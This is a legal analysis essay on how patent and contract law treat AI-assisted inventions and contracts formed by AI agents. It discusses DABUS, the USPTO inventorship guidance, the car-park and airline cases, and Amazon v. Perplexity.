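The first factor's reference to reduction to practice covers inventions that nobody can conceive until an experiment succeeds. Skilled testing alone does not otherwise make someone an inventor, so the NIH scientists in the AZT case would still have lost.

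Under the Pannu factors, a joint inventor can contribute less than a sole inventor must, because the other inventors supply the rest of the idea. That reason does not apply when part of the idea comes from a machine, because no other inventor supplied that part.

### The US patent office's two answers

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first dealt with this gap in February 2024, in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The guidance applied the Pannu factors to a person working alone with an AI system. That person had to contribute significantly to every one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it protects.

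The USPTO added principles for judging significance. Merely presenting a problem to an AI system would not make someone an inventor, but constructing a prompt to elicit a particular solution might. This distinction follows from decisions about people, including one in which VerHoef had recognised the problem of connecting a harness cord to a dog's toes and Lamb had proposed the answer. Recognising the problem did not make VerHoef the sole inventor.

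Recognising the machine's output as an invention was not necessarily enough either, especially if people of ordinary skill would see that it was useful. Someone could qualify as an inventor by significantly changing the output or, in some cases, by using it in a successful experiment. Designing or training a system to solve a specific problem might count, but owning or overseeing it would not. Stephen Thaler would have struggled to qualify under these principles, since he said that he had not built DABUS for any particular problem or trained it on special data.

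The USPTO rescinded its earlier guidance in full in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the Pannu factors to deciding which of several human beings are joint inventors. Because an AI system is not a person, joint inventorship does not arise when one person works with an AI system, and the USPTO asks only whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. Inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help, and the USPTO cites an 1853 case about Samuel Morse in which the Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether an inventor learns from books or from conversation with experts.

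The comparison with laboratory equipment poorly describes a system that proposes the answer, because a microscope does not give its user a finished design. The USPTO itself accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas". But its legal point does not depend on the comparison, because rules for sharing credit among inventors have no obvious use when only one person could be an inventor.

The new approach is nominally stricter for a person working alone with a machine. Under the 2024 guidance, a significant contribution was enough even if the machine supplied the rest of the idea, whereas the traditional test requires the person to have had a definite idea of everything in the claim. The new approach may still prove more lenient in practice if a person can conceive an invention by reading it. Someone who reads a complete design on a screen then has a definite idea of it. Reading another person's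 design does not count as conception, because the reader took the idea from another inventor. If the machine is only equipment, there is no other inventor, and the revised guidance contains no replacement for that rule.

The better view is probably that receiving an idea is not the same as forming one. A passage on plant patents in the USPTO's revised guidance offers some support. A plant's inventor must have noticed that the plant was unusual and also contributed to creating it, and the USPTO applies this requirement to plants that people develop with AI. However, plants have their own section of the Patent Act, and the guidance does not bind the courts.

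### Naming the user in Europe

The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* decision of 11 June 2024 starts from a different idea of what an inventor contributes. Thaler had proposed four ways of filling in the German paperwork. He first asked to name DABUS, care of himself, as the inventor. If that failed, he wanted to name no inventor. His third proposal was to name himself and add to the description that an AI called DABUS had created the invention. His last was to name himself as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate it.

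The court accepted only the last version. The extra sentence in the third version cast doubt on whether Thaler was claiming to be the inventor. The wording about prompting presented DABUS as a means he had used, and the court treated this wording as legally irrelevant but harmless.

Under established German case law, a joint inventor's contribution does not have to be inventive by itself. The courts exclude contributions that had no influence on the overall success and those made on someone else's instructions. The Federal Court of Justice concluded that, when an AI system helped find the invention, a human contribution that significantly influenced the overall success is enough for inventorship. Because the German test is based on a person's influence on the result, someone who never had the idea can meet it, whereas American courts look at what was in the person's mind.

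The court did not decide how close a person's contribution must be to the invention. It listed possibilities that German scholars dispute, including manufacturing or owning the system, training it specially, starting the search, and checking and selecting its results. It also did not find that Thaler had invented the container. It said the patent office cannot check, during the application, whether an applicant's legal assessment of who invented something is correct. Anyone who claims to be the true inventor can bring separate proceedings.

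The Swiss Federal Administrative Court did reach a view on Thaler's contribution in its June 2025 judgment. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), an inventor must contribute to the AI process and recognise the existence of the invention. The law firm Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* explains that the court relied on the fact that Thaler had trained DABUS, provided data and recognised the output as a technical solution. Thaler had told other patent offices that the machine, and no person, recognised what was new.

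In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), a European Patent Office (EPO) board of appeal agreed that a person can be the inventor of something developed with AI, but again turned Thaler down. Thaler had named himself on the form but stated in an addendum that DABUS had conceived the invention, which the board found contradictory. He also offered the exact German wording that had succeeded in Germany, but the board refused it, partly because he had put it on a form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor. He finally offered a form with only his own name on it, and the board held that this came too late.

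In the UK, Lord Kitchin remarked that the case might have gone differently if Thaler had called DABUS his tool. Two days later, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor in a related application. The High Court of England and Wales rejected the form on 1 September 2025 in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*.

In the ruling on Thaler's claim to be the inventor, the judge, Michael Tappin KC, accepted that Thaler's belief could have changed and considered only the papers that came with the new form. Those papers still stated that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that Thaler was not an inventor "under traditional criteria", so the claim was "obviously defective". IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on an intellectual property blog, presents the ruling more broadly, as a refusal to let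 Thaler change his story.

Tappin declined to say how much a user of AI must contribute. He refused permission to appeal in a second judgment of the same name (November 2025), but Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly. Lord Kitchin's remark was still untested, because Thaler had never described DABUS simply as his tool.

### One compound, three levels of human input

Suppose a chemist wants an additive to stop steel from rusting in seawater, and the patent would claim one new compound. In the easiest case, she draws the molecule, works out how to make it, and asks an AI system to predict whether it will stick to steel. She has conceived the compound under US law. The system's prediction has the same role as the NIH tests, and she would have conceived the compound even if the system had wrongly predicted failure. She also meets the German test, since the whole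 solution came from her.

The case becomes harder if the system predicts that her molecule will fall apart and generates a different arrangement of atoms, which she adopts. Under the 2024 guidance, she would have needed only to contribute significantly to the final compound. The traditional test requires her to have conceived every feature of the claim, although she can rely on the rule that inventors may use ideas from other sources.

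Suppose that she describes the problem, the system returns 500 candidate compounds, and she picks one. In the US, whether she counts as the inventor depends on how she picked it. If the system ranked the candidates and supplied recipes, and she took the first, she did little more than accept its answer. She has a much stronger claim if she discarded the toxic ones, made twenty and found by experiment that one worked. The 2024 guidance expressly recognised that a successful experiment could support such a claim. It cited a 2020 decision that recognised a scientist as a joint inventor after he found relevant sequences with an automated database search and then tested tumours.

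The chemist got both the compound's structure and its use from the machine, whereas Rideout and her colleagues, who also chose a compound from many, supplied the idea of using AZT against HIV themselves. Under the 2025 guidance, the result therefore depends on whether the chemist can conceive a compound by reading about it. Her case is easier in Germany. The court left open whether selecting from a system's results is enough to make someone an inventor, but choosing the one compound in 500 that works seems a clear example of significantly influencing the outcome.

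Finally, suppose she types only that she wants an additive to stop steel from rusting in seawater. The system chooses a compound, plans how to make it and directs a robotic laboratory that confirms the result. Neither version of the US guidance treats a general goal like hers as conception. In Germany she could truthfully write that she prompted the system to generate the invention, and the patent office would have no reason to refuse the form. Her claim to be the inventor would be much less certain to survive a later challenge. The system would not have run without her sentence, but anybody who wanted rust-free steel could have typed it, so it is hard to call her contribution significant.

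### An invention that nobody conceived

If the chemist in the last example is not the inventor, there may be no inventor. The developer trained the system without this problem in mind, and the company that owns it made no specific contribution. US law then appears to leave the compound unpatentable, even if it is new and useful. The 2024 guidance explicitly required applicants to cancel or amend any claim to which no human contributed significantly. The 2025 guidance does not repeat this, but the same result follows if a person must have conceived the invention.

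*Pannu* explains that a patent owner can normally save a patent that names the wrong inventors by correcting the names, but here there would be no correct name to substitute. *Pannu* applied a provision that does not govern newer applications, but the USPTO still treats wrong inventorship as a reason for rejecting a claim.

The USPTO defended this result in 2024 partly by arguing that patents on purely machine-made inventions could hold people back by "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". If machines can produce such inventions cheaply, the public also has less reason to grant a monopoly in exchange for them. That argument is persuasive for an idea that costs almost nothing to put into use, but weaker for drugs, because a company still has to pay for clinical trials even if a machine identified the compound.

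The German court and the EPO board denied that the problem arises. The German court found that no existing system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant can always identify a human contribution. The EPO board reasoned similarly, and added that European patent law does not exclude AI-generated inventions, but that they could not be protected if no human were treated as their inventor. The law firm Finnegan noted that the position in the German decision might change if systems could one day search without human preparation or influence.

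Somebody has to build and start any system, so an invention made with one will nearly always involve some human influence. That does not guarantee a human inventor under the German test, which requires a significant influence on the overall success. If building a general-purpose system were enough, its developers would have a claim to be inventors of whatever their customers discovered with it. If it is not enough, then when a user states only a goal, the invention may have no human inventor in Germany either.

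### Whether the rules reward applicants who overstate their part

Thaler complained to the High Court that he was worse off for having been open about DABUS, because an applicant who had named themselves as inventor and not mentioned AI would have faced no objection. Tappin replied that this was "no doubt correct". Counsel for the UK patent office had told the Supreme Court the same thing. Neither the German office nor the EPO verifies the inventor's name, and the USPTO presumes that it is right. The chemist who stated only a goal could therefore get a patent by naming herself as inventor and not mentioning the AI.

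A competitor accused of infringement can challenge the named inventor in court. This is a real threat to valuable patents, the ones most worth litigating, but it is weaker when the other contributor is a machine rather than a person. Under *Pannu*, a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence that a patent omits an inventor. Iolab had a human witness in that case, Link, who had written to express surprise that Pannu was "listed as the sole inventor". With a machine there is no such witness, and the best evidence would be the record of prompts and answers, which the patent owner may hold or may have deleted.

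In the US, besides swearing the inventor's oath, applicants owe the USPTO a duty of candour. In 2024 the USPTO warned that this duty could cover evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution, although it expected applicants would rarely need to submit anything. The 2025 guidance omits this warning but does not change the regulation that imposes the duty, so deliberate lying is still risky. The rules do less to deter an applicant who sincerely takes a generous view of their own contribution, which is easy to do when the legal test is this unclear.

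Tappin suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, "as the USPTO has done". This overstated the American position, since the USPTO had only reminded applicants of a general duty and had not created a labelling requirement. A specific rule would at least make it a breach not to identify such inventions, but it would still rely on applicants to report themselves.

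The German approach more directly reduces the incentive to exaggerate the human contribution. If a modest contribution is enough, applicants can mention the machine without losing the patent. But the lower the threshold, the less we can infer from the inventor's name about who had the idea. The wording also still matters, since on the same facts Thaler failed in Germany when he wrote that DABUS had created the invention and succeeded when he wrote that he had prompted DABUS to generate it.

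## Agreement to a contract when no human takes part

A contract can form without any person knowing of it at the time. Trading programs buy from one another faster than anyone could read the price, and airline websites sell seats without any employee knowing of the sale. This seems odd because a contract normally requires an offer, a matching acceptance and an intention to be legally bound, all of which sound like mental events.

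Most of the difficulty disappears because contract law looks mainly to objective intent, a rule known as the objective theory of contract. A company that puts up a website with prices and a "buy" button has behaved like a company willing to sell at those prices, and nobody there has to form the intention again for each sale. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) explains that an offeror's ignorance that somebody has accepted does not prevent a contract. This was already true before computers, as in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), where a company that had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy owed the money to a customer it had never heard of.

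A court can use the objective theory to interpret a party's conduct, but it must first be satisfied that the conduct was that party's. Attributing a machine's conduct to a party is easy to accept when a person fixed the terms in advance and the machine only applied them, but harder when software generates terms that nobody selected.

### The machine as a standing offer

English lawyers usually start with the Court of Appeal's decision in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970). In 1964, Francis Thornton drove to a new automatic car park, where a notice outside listed the charges and stated that owners parked at their own risk. At the entrance, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. He glanced at the time on it and put it in his pocket. Small print made the ticket subject to conditions displayed inside the car park, one of which excluded the company's liability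 for injuries to customers. Thornton was severely injured in an accident when he came back for his car, and the trial judge found the company half to blame.

The company could rely on the exclusion only if it was part of the contract. In older cases about railway tickets, judges had treated the ticket as an offer, which the passenger accepted by keeping it. Lord Denning called this a fiction, since hardly anyone read the conditions. A passenger could at least hand the ticket back to the clerk, whereas a customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it", without changing anything. Denning therefore reasoned that the machine's owner makes the offer earlier, by presenting the machine as ready to take money on the terms of any notice beside it, and that the customer accepts by paying. Thornton had accepted when his car turned the light green, so the conditions on the ticket came too late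 to be part of the contract.

On this analysis, the owner made an offer to everyone on the day the machine went into service. Only the customer acts at the moment of contract, so the machine does not agree to anything.

Only Lord Denning gave the explanation of contracting by machine that lawyers cite *Thornton* for. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his view on when the parties had made the contract, and Sir Gordon Willmer declined to discuss what he called a difficult question. All three judges agreed that the company had not drawn the exclusion to Thornton's attention in time, which was enough to decide the appeal. The company could not easily deny that there was a contract, because its own defence depended on one.

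Denning's account suits a machine that can do only one thing. A sales chatbot that can lower a price or waive a fee has no notice beside it listing the terms. To apply his account to the chatbot, a court would have to say that the company offers to deal on whatever terms the software produces, an offer few companies would knowingly make.

Some American judges took the machine's lack of a mind more literally. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) discusses two such cases, which supporters of legal agency for software had cited in arguing that treating machines as tools gives inconsistent results. In *Marsh v. American Locker Co.*, the court supposedly could not find that a locker company had taken charge of a customer's property, because a coin-operated locker cannot consent. In *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank*, leaving a bag in a bank's night safe did not make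 the bank the customer's debtor, because an inanimate safe could not do what was needed to accept the deposit.

These judges should have looked for consent in what the locker company or the bank had led its customers to expect, as Denning would have done. The bank might still have won, since nobody can know how much money is in a bag until someone opens it, but that reason doesn't depend on whether a safe has a mind. Another American court had less difficulty with the subject in 1933, when it held in *McCaughn v. American Meter Co.* that a coin-operated gas meter made sales "without any working human agency".

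### Insurance software and contracts between programs

The software in the next English case had a more complex task. Software Solutions Partners supplied a system that insurance brokers used to arrange policies. A broker typed in a customer's details, and the software returned matching policies from participating insurers. According to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), Customs first ruled that the software could assess and accept risk on the insurers' behalf, but in 2004 it decided that the company's services were not exempt from VAT, a sales tax. The company sought judicial review, and the judge had to consider how the insurance contracts were formed.

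The judge relied on Lord Denning's reasoning about a ticket machine. According to a lawyer's commentary on JD Supra, each insurer held the software out as the automatic medium for making contracts. Once the broker had entered the details, the contract needed no further human involvement.

This extends *Thornton* a long way. Every driver at the car park got the same terms, whereas the insurance software had to work out from the details which policies were available. Still, the software was applying the insurers' earlier decisions about which risks they would cover. The broker, who was human, also knew that a transaction was under way.

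Two parties may both be using programs without either knowing it. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) argues that the usual analysis then fails. The law firm accepts that a seller can automate an offer, but acceptance in English law requires an act, and a program that only executes instructions may be unable to distinguish accepting an offer from making one. If both programs only make offers, there is no agreement, because "cross-offers are not acceptances of each other".

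The parties, or the market they trade on, can define what counts as an offer and an acceptance, so nobody has to find out whether a program can recognise either. For example, an exchange's rules can provide that an order waiting on the system is an offer and that a later matching order accepts it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal found binding contracts between two trading programs, although neither side had known in advance whether a trade would take place or at what price. The Law Commission concluded in *Smart contracts*, its November 2021 advice to the UK government, that existing law could accommodate contracts written partly or wholly in code.

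The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. It was therefore natural to treat each trade as carrying out a decision a human had already made. This explanation fits less well for an AI agent built on a language model, which may give different responses to the same request and choose terms its user never considered.

### An insurance policy that nobody meant to reinstate

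In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, an insurer's computer had revived a customer's policy. The insurer argued that this was not the company's decision.

Alfred Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when the payment had reached him. By 6 October, the claims staff knew about the accident and doubted that the company had to pay. Meanwhile, another division had entered the payment into the computer, which had no information about the accident and automatically issued a reinstatement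 backdated to 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, before the accident. The company posted the reinstatement on 10 October and did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that it was refusing cover.

State Farm was entitled to refuse insurance for an accident that had already happened, unless it had waived that right. Under Kansas law, a party waives a known right only by giving it up intentionally, with knowledge of all the facts. State Farm blamed the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". The court replied that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". It said the company's staff had the relevant knowledge before the notice went out, and that one part of a company cannot claim ignorance of what another part knows. Dame could also have prevented the backdating by including the time of payment.

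The court was right to reject the computer as an excuse, since an insurer that had made the same mistake with index cards would have had no better defence. But its finding that State Farm acted *intentionally* is hard to accept if the word has its ordinary meaning. The employees who knew about the accident did not want to cover it, and the computer had no information about it. The court attributed the reinstatement to errors and oversights by State Farm's staff, and an oversight is nearly the opposite of an intentional choice.

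An objective reading supports the result better. Bockhorst had told State Farm's agent the truth, and the company then sent him a document that covered the time of the accident and left it uncorrected for more than five weeks. A reasonable customer would have concluded that he was insured. The case is therefore good authority that a company cannot disown output merely because its computer produced it, but it is weaker authority on output that no human error explains, because the court could identify specific people who should have acted differently.

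### How a human being would read the message

In a German case, an airline was not bound by a contract that its booking system had apparently made. In September 2009 a customer booked flights from Dresden to Larnaca for himself and a companion. For the second passenger he typed "noch unbekannt", German for "still unknown", as both first name and surname. The booking page warned that names could not be changed later and had to match the passenger's identity document. The system accepted the entry, sent a confirmation in the name of "Mr. Noch unbekannt" and collected €365.42 for both seats. When the customer telephoned with his companion's name, the airline told him it was too late. He flew alone and sued for the second fare and for compensation for denied boarding.

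In *Flugticketbuchung unter Einsatz elektronischer Kommunikationsmittel* (2012), a ruling on electronic flight booking, the German Federal Court of Justice held that there was no contract for a second seat, even though the customer's entry and the airline's confirmation matched word for word. It reasoned that the person or company using a computer system, not the system itself, makes and receives declarations. A declaration therefore means what its human addressee may take it to mean in good faith and in light of ordinary practice, regardless of how the software is likely to process it.

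The court applied this test to both parties. The airline had to read "still unknown" as a request to name the passenger later, since nobody would take it for a name. The airline had left out an automatic check on names because of the cost. But the customer had seen the warning and could not reasonably think that the airline had agreed to his request just because its system repeated his words. The airline had to refund €182.71 and pay part of his legal costs. He got no compensation for denied boarding because he never had a confirmed booking for the second seat.

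The court accepted that an automated confirmation can still be an acceptance if it states that the company will carry out the order without reservation. Its test mainly stops people from treating a gap in a program as a concession by the company. That seems sensible, since otherwise a customer could put any demand into a free-text field and hold the company to it.

The same test could work against companies whose software writes its own replies. Suppose the airline's chatbot had replied, "That's fine, you can give us the second name later." A human reader could reasonably take that as the airline's agreement. A contradictory warning elsewhere on the page might still help the airline, but the customer's case would be much stronger. The court described the booking system as a means of communication, which is accurate for a form that repeats what someone types but less natural for a program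 that composes the answer.

When both parties use software, a judge has to imagine a human recipient on each side. Contract law already relies on an imaginary reasonable person, so this is not a serious obstacle. The judge can still ask how someone in the recipient's position, with the same information, would have understood the message.

### What the statutes provide

American legislators wanted to prevent challenges to electronic contracts based solely on the lack of human involvement. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts or answers a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can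 also form a contract with an individual who does something they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. According to the official comments, which Seng and Tan quote, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule with an explicit condition. A contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Congress did not define the phrase. UETA's section on attribution provides only that an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which may be proved in any manner.

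This is close to circular. If a thief places an order with a stolen password, the court can look for evidence of who was at the keyboard. But if a company's software places an order the company had forbidden, everyone may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the order was the company's act. The statutes also don't specify whether an AI agent's contract binds the customer who gave the agent its task or the business that runs it. The omission was probably deliberate. Both statutes remove one objection to automated contracts, that no human took part, and leave the courts to decide under the general law who is bound and to what.

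The UETA comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and state that its user is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". This is a poor reason for the rule, because it seems to weaken as software becomes more autonomous. The drafters themselves thought that AI might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and that courts might then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. A better reason is that the user chose the software, benefits from it and is usually better placed than the other party to limit what it can spend.

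According to a working paper from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), it may be hard to trace the output of a highly autonomous system to the will of any particular party. UNCITRAL adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the text that December. The UN Information Service (2024) describes the model law as covering AI, smart contracts and dealings between machines. A model law is a template for national legislatures and is not binding until they enact it.

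Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attribution. If they have not, an action by an automated system is attributed to whoever used the system to perform it. Attribution does not fail solely because the outcome was unexpected, so an insurer in State Farm's position could not rely on surprise alone. But the article expressly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, so an order can be attributed to a company without binding it.

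Article 8 deals with some of those consequences. Broadly, the other party may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This protects the user against someone who tries to profit from an obvious malfunction, but an innocent supplier can still hold the user to the deal.

The Model Law replaces the vague "attributable" with the question of who used the system and for what purpose. This is an improvement, but the question may not be easy to answer when a shopper instructs an AI agent that another company runs on its own servers. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the Model Law into EU law or rely on softer measures such as voluntary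 contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) already offers draft terms for businesses, although the European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May 2026.

### An order for 10,000 instead of 100

Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 100 hinges at $3 each, but the software orders 10,000 from a supplier's website, which automatically confirms the order. The supplier bills the furniture maker $30,000 instead of $300. Lawyers have three main ways of describing the software's role, and they lead to different results.

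On the instrument view, which Seng and Tan defend, the software is an extension of the furniture maker, so the order is the furniture maker's own. They borrow an illustration from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays later. The owner must pay for the beer even though the dog is not a legal agent. Likewise, the furniture maker has ordered 10,000 hinges. This seems fair if the supplier regularly receives orders of that size from new customers, because it had no way to detect the mistake and the furniture maker could have set a spending limit.

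But the instrument view determines only whose order it was. Suppose the furniture maker has bought 100 hinges every month for two years. A human sales clerk who saw an order for 10,000 would probably telephone to check, and under the German court's test the supplier would likely have reason to doubt the order too. A court could find that no reasonable supplier would have thought the furniture maker wanted 10,000 hinges, or it could apply the rules on unilateral mistake, which may release the furniture maker if the supplier knew of the error. UETA lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that provision does not help here because the error came from the buyer's own software.

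If the software is only a messenger, it carries a declaration that the furniture maker has already made. English law has a very close precedent in *Henkel v Pape* (1870). A buyer who had earlier asked about fifty rifles sent a telegram ordering three, but the telegraph clerk transmitted "the" instead of "three", and the seller sent fifty. The court held that the buyer had to pay for only three, because the clerk was authorised only to send the message as the buyer had given it. German law gives the recipient more protection. Under section 120 of the Civil Code, the sender can rescind a declaration that a messenger transmitted incorrectly, but normally has to compensate a recipient who relied on it in good faith.

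The messenger theory works if the furniture maker wrote an order for 100 hinges and a transmission fault changed the number to 10,000. It fails if the software set the quantity at 10,000 after predicting a shortage and detecting a bulk discount, because the furniture maker had only instructed its software and had written no message to the supplier that could be garbled. AI agents are useful largely because their users do not have to write the message, so the theory fails in the cases where users would most want to rely on it.

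The last possibility is to treat the software as a legal agent. Its actual authority covered 100 hinges, so the furniture maker would owe $30,000 only if the software had apparent authority for the larger order. That depends on what the furniture maker led the supplier to believe. Opening a business account and connecting the software to it might suggest that the supplier could trust any order within the credit limit. Two years of small orders, or an earlier warning that a manager must approve anything above 500, would suggest that it could not.

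In practice this gives much the same answers as the instrument view combined with an objective reading of the order. The two differ when the supplier is blameless but the furniture maker did nothing to suggest that the software could place such an order. Under agency law the furniture maker is not bound. If a human agent had placed the order without authority, the supplier could sue them for breaking an implied promise that they had authority. Seng and Tan point out that software cannot make such a promise, and that nobody could enforce one against it. The supplier would therefore bear the loss, even though the furniture maker chose the software and gave it access to the account.

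The instrument view is therefore the best of the three for this case, as long as the court also asks how the order would have looked to a reasonable supplier. Judges can use the idea of authority as evidence of what the supplier should have believed without treating the program as a person. Seng and Tan rest their case partly on the claim that existing systems have no true autonomy and cannot handle a wide variety of new tasks, which makes it harder to defend than it needs to be. General-purpose AI agents have made the second part out of date since 2021. Holding the furniture maker to its order does not depend on either part.

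### When an AI agent clicks "I agree"

No court appears to have decided, from 2025 through early December 2026, whether an AI agent that accepts a website's terms binds its user to them. Under the existing statutes, a user is unlikely to escape the terms merely because no human clicked the button. If a user asks an AI agent to open an account that requires agreeing to the terms, a reasonable website operator would take the agent's click as the user's assent.

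Unusual terms are more difficult. American courts generally enforce online terms only if the user had reasonable notice of them and clearly showed agreement. In *Thornton*, Denning thought that a clause as sweeping as the car park's would have to be in red ink with a red hand pointing to it. An AI agent can process 40 pages of small print in seconds without such a warning, but its user may never see the terms.

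Under agency law, notice to a legal agent generally counts as notice to the principal. If the software is only a tool, that rule does not apply, and the user could argue that the operator gave notice to nobody. This argument is weakest where the user let the software accept terms unseen, much as people can sign documents without reading them. It is stronger where the operator knew that AI agents were placing the orders and put an onerous clause where only software was likely to find it.

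## Whether the user, the developer or the software performed the act

In the contract cases, the car park, the insurer and the airline each ran the machine whose output it disputed. Once a judge had ruled out holding the machine itself responsible, only the company running it was left. With AI agents, that role is often split between a user, who gives the software a task, and a developer, who wrote the software and may still be operating it while it carries out the task. When a third party objects to what the software did, a court may have to decide which of them is responsible.

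### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the reduction did not apply to completed trips. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, so Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

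In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

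The argument that the chatbot was a separate entity made the case famous, but it would not have been enough for Air Canada to avoid liability even if it had been right. The airline would normally have been liable if a call-centre employee had given Moffatt the same answer. It needed to show that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers, which is hard to do when the chatbot is on the company's own website.

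The decision is final between Moffatt and Air Canada, but attribution was easy because Moffatt had only asked a question and was dealing with the airline, not with whoever built its chatbot.

### How Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, two parties could plausibly have been the actor. Perplexity, an AI company, released the web browser Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's own computer, and it includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant.

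Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026) describes what happens when a user asks Perplexity's Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon. Every request that reaches Amazon therefore comes from the user's computer, even though Perplexity's servers supply the instructions.

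Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

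Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. The victim must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so.

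On 9 March 2026 a trial judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which restrains the defendant until the court can decide the whole case. She had indicated at the hearing that the case was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, on her reasoning, an AI agent's continued access can be unlawful once the website forbids it, even if the account holder has agreed.

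Chesney took that rule from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit decision that no court had yet applied to an AI agent, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while Perplexity appealed, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

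### "A tool, not a person"

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. His colleague John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Both remarks come from a news report on Stockopedia. The panel did not need to answer Hinderaker's question, because the user plainly intended to visit Amazon. But the question arises directly when an agent leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's system.

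Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that Apple does not become the shopper when Safari fills in a customer's address and card number at checkout. It also argued that software has no intent, so any intent belonged to the user. Amazon replied that Safari mostly displays pages, while Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working autonomously and behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's because it followed instructions from Perplexity's servers.

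The Ninth Circuit set aside the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith read "whoever" as referring to a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He supported this by quoting a statutory definition of "whoever" that covers individuals, corporations and other associations. That definition comes from the federal firearms chapter, but the Dictionary Act, which the Federal Circuit used in the DABUS case, defines the word in much the same way for federal law generally.

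This ruled out the Assistant as the party that had accessed Amazon, but not Perplexity, which falls within "whoever" because it is a corporation. Amazon argued that the tool was Perplexity's, so it did not need the tool to be a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) nevertheless describes the primary issue as whether the AI tool was a person.

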